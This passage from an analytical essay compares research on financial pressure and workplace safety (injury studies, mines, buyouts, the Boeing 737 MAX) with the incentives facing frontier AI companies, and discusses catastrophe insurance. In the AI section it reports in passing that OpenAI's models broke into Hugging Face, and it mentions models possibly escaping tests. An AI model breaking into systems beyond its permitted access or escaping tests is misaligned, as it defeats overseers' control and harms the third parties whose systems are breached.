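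Companies improve safety by replacing worn machines, training staff and stopping work for repairs. This spending pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure, so a company short of cash may be quick to cut it. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examined injuries at more than 25,000 workplaces belonging to 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt was higher by an amount equal to about 22 percent of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. Injuries did not predict later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the borrowing.

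Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2008 credit dried up, which hurt companies whose loans happened to be due.
- Changes in the oil price gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

Together these events imply that a typical increase in cash flow (one standard deviation) lowers injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. Cohn and Wardlaw could not rule out other causes, and only 19 companies were exposed to the oil price. But any other explanation would have to fit three unrelated events.

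Lenders can add to the pressure. When a company breaks the conditions of a loan, its creditors gain more say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that the resulting cost-cutting leads to more injuries. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance the company, so they could affect safety in this way even though they have few votes.

### Profit targets and strong demand

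Listed companies are also under pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or barely beat these forecasts with companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The sample covered 868 companies, according to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), an article reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers. Injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher at companies that met or barely beat the forecast. Those companies had given employees more work and cut discretionary spending, which includes training and maintenance.

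Companies that missed their forecasts badly had fewer injuries than those that just met them, so poor results alone don't explain the injuries. A manager can make up a $1m shortfall by postponing repairs, but not a $500m one. BYU News reports that the researcher Peter Madsen found a similar pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that profits were above or below it. This doesn't fit well with Rose's result, because it means some airlines with very poor profits were relatively safe.

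Analysts may also have a good effect on safety. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries and more discussion of safety on their earnings calls. But analysts need information to ask about safety, and Anthropic's filing gives no figure for safety spending.

If shortage of money were the whole problem, rising sales would solve it. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, tested this with American metal mines, which can't control the world price of what they dig up. A higher price affects accidents in three ways:

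change in accidents = increase from faster production + increase from less training − decrease from better equipment.

When the price of what a mine produces rises, the mine can afford better equipment, but each hour spent on training or repairs costs it more in lost sales. The second effect was stronger. A 1 percent rise in the price led to 0.15 percent more injuries per worker and 0.13 percent more safety violations.

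Charles and colleagues then looked at what happened at a mine when the price rose for a different metal that its parent company mined elsewhere. The parent could give the mine more cash, but the mine had no new reason to hurry, and its injuries fell. So extra money made mines safer when it came without extra demand. AI companies usually get both at once. When customers want more than a company can supply, the company has more money for safety research, but it also gives up more revenue for each chip it uses on that research.

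### Public and private owners

Coal mines provide the most worrying evidence about going public. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) followed American mines as they passed from private to listed owners, or as their owners sold shares to the public. Violations that inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57 percent. Gilje and Wittry found no increase in the violations most likely to cause accidents, so the extra risks that listed owners took were ones that usually go unpunished. Deaths rose four-fold relative to the average. Output per hour rose by 13.2 percent, worth roughly $3.2m a year to an average mine.

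These effects appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that shareholders can't easily tell bad luck from bad management, so managers cut corners to protect their jobs. If the same is true of AI, the danger at Anthropic would come during a slump in its market, not during the boom in which it listed. However, only 68 of the 1,411 owners in the study were ever public, and deaths are rare enough that a few disasters can change the results greatly.

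Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, which compared listed companies with similar private ones across many industries. Injury rates were about 8 percent lower at listed companies even before adjustment for other differences, according to the paper's appendix. Journalists wrote more about safety at listed companies, and regulators inspected them more often and fined them more heavily. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones.

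Both findings may be right, since listed companies could attract enough scrutiny to prevent common injuries while still risking rare ones. Disclosure can also improve safety. Gilje and Wittry cite a study of mines whose owners had to start including safety records in their financial reports. Safety at those mines then improved, and productivity fell.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell by 11.1 to 15.0 percent over the four years after private equity firms bought listed companies. The study compared 13,452 workplaces involved in 244 buyouts with similar workplaces elsewhere. Buyouts usually load companies with debt, which ought to make work more dangerous, and injuries fell less where the buyout involved more debt. That fits the earlier work by Cohn and Wardlaw, but better management seems to have outweighed the effect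 of the debt. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected much more information about what was happening in the company. Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed, which may mean that the buyout relieved short-term pressure.

Board independence may also affect safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) summarises a study in which the likelihood of safety violations fell by 17 percent, relative to the average, at companies that had to make their boards more independent. OpenAI has moved little towards board independence, since its two boards have nearly the same members.

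The next table compares the injury studies by showing how many injuries each finding implies at workplaces that would otherwise have had 1,000.

| Change | Injuries | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Debt higher by one standard deviation | 1,056 | Cohn and Wardlaw |
| Cash flow higher by one standard deviation | 881–916 | Cohn and Wardlaw |
| Profits that meet or barely beat forecasts | 1,050–1,150 | Caskey and Ozel |
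| Metal price 10 percent higher | 1,015 | Charles and colleagues |
| Private equity buyout | 850–889 | Cohn and colleagues |

None of these effects is large enough to turn a safe company into a dangerous one. A buyout that brings closer supervision can undo more harm than a typical increase in debt causes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

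Boeing had plenty of money, making a record profit of more than $10bn in 2018, but it faced pressure from a competitor. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010, and in 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing responded by updating the 737, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new plane.

The fullest official account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, which the Democratic majority on the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published in 2020. The committee found that managers were under heavy pressure to control costs and keep to the schedule, and that the programme had a countdown clock. Boeing also wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1m off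 the price of each plane if its pilots needed that training, which would have come to $150m on Southwest's first order. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead regulators to require more testing and training.

Some people at Boeing noticed the danger. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. Yet the chief project engineer, who approved a more powerful version of MCAS in 2016, told the committee he had not known it relied on one sensor.

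Warnings from the factory did reach senior managers. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson testified that when he said the military would have stopped for less, the programme head replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation. Production continued. The committee did not find that factory mistakes caused either crash, so this episode is evidence only of how Boeing treated bad news.

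The FAA could have refused to certify the plane, but it had delegated much of the checking to about 1,500 Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Four of the employees who did this work for the FAA knew about the test pilot's slow reaction, and none told the agency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation regulators, also found signs of undue pressure and concluded that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge it.

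After the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency sent pilots a reminder and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the plane only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

Boeing's board could also have intervened, but it had no committee responsible for safety. In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders sue the directors for failing to oversee safety. The directors settled for $237.5m, which their insurers paid.

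Commercial pressure did not cause everything that went wrong. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including a badly repaired sensor and the airline's failure to ground the plane after a similar fault the day before. But neither mistake should have been enough to bring down an airliner.

### What carries over to AI companies

Boeing resembles a frontier AI company in several ways. It set its timetable in response to a competitor's product, much as Google did after ChatGPT. It did most of its own safety testing and knew far more about its product than any regulator. People who saw warning signs couldn't stop the work, as happened before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Boeing was still under pressure when it was profitable, which weakens the argument that AI companies will be careful once they can afford to be.

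But the FAA had the legal power to keep the MAX out of the air, whereas American AI companies don't need a regulator's approval before they release a model. The FAA can also control the pace of production. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency capped Boeing's production of the plane at 38 a month, and did not raise the cap until October 2025. Supporters of pacing want something similar for AI, although a regulator can count aeroplanes more easily than it can measure progress in research.

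The statistical studies are harder to apply. Injuries happen every day, and their victims can complain, join unions or ask for higher pay. The AI disasters that worry researchers most have never happened, and most of the victims would be people with no connection to the company. Suppose five companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If each company's risk were twice as high, the chance would still be about 36 percent. A good record so far is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is the lower one.

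Common accidents can also be a poor guide to rare ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe. Similarly, an AI company could reduce everyday complaints about rude or inaccurate answers without learning whether its models might escape from a test. The coal mine study is the most relevant to AI because Gilje and Wittry measured unlikely dangers separately, but even they counted a kind of accident that regulators already understood.

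### Liability, insurance and investigators

Rose notes that passengers, employees and insurers have strong reasons to watch how safe an airline is and penalise a careless one. AI companies face some of the same pressure. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides, and Meta's settlement with state attorneys general cost it $10bn in one quarter. But a company can pay only what it has, and lawyers call it "judgment-proof" if it could cause more damage than it could pay for.

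Imagine a company worth $250bn whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2tn of damage. The expected damage is $2bn a year, so society would gain from spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than $250bn, so its own expected loss is only $250m a year. If its founders are optimists who put the chance at 1 in 10,000, they will estimate that loss at only $25m a year, an eightieth of the expected damage to society.

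Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that frontier AI companies have several such reasons to underestimate rare disasters. They are competing for market share, and some may not survive. Their venture-backed industry also attracts overconfident founders. Safety research has large upfront costs, while much of the benefit goes to competitors. One company's accident could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but that company would bear only part of the loss.

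Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. The insurer would have to pay for a disaster, so it would want to inspect the developers, charge more for risky behaviour and fund safety research. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers so that each has a reason to watch the others. The law would bar a developer from relying on an insurer it alone owned, because the risk would stay with the developer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though that company did not fund the research.

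There is some evidence that insurance can offset financial pressure. American employers pay for insurance that compensates injured workers, and Caskey and Ozel found that the link between profit forecasts and injuries was stronger where an employer's premiums depended less on its injury claims. But insurers can price workplace injuries because they have records of so many. They have no record of AI catastrophes, so they would have to guess at premiums, which might be far too low or too high.

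Trout discusses this objection and two others, that insurers would become a powerful lobby and that governments might treat insurance as a substitute for regulation. Insurance can also make companies less careful by moving the cost of an accident to someone else, as it did for Boeing's directors. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply only superficially and hide information. A policy would also be worth little after a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurer.

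Insurance cover for AI risks is small so far. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for new AI risks. That is less than its adjusted losses over three days a year later. A requirement to insure against catastrophes would therefore have to create most of the insurance market it needed.

Aviation also has public investigators who are independent of the manufacturer and publish their findings. Within a year of the first MAX crash, Indonesian investigators had publicly explained how MCAS contributed to it. By contrast, OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in itself, although it also asked outsiders to review it. California now requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but reporting an incident doesn't ensure that it is independently investigated.

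Companies can learn a lot from other companies' disasters. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found that in the second year after a mining disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18 to 80 percent. Productivity also fell by 11 percent, and the lost output was worth about two and a half times as much as the improvement in safety. Mine owners could give up output for safety after a disaster because the mines, and most of the people who depended on them, had survived it.
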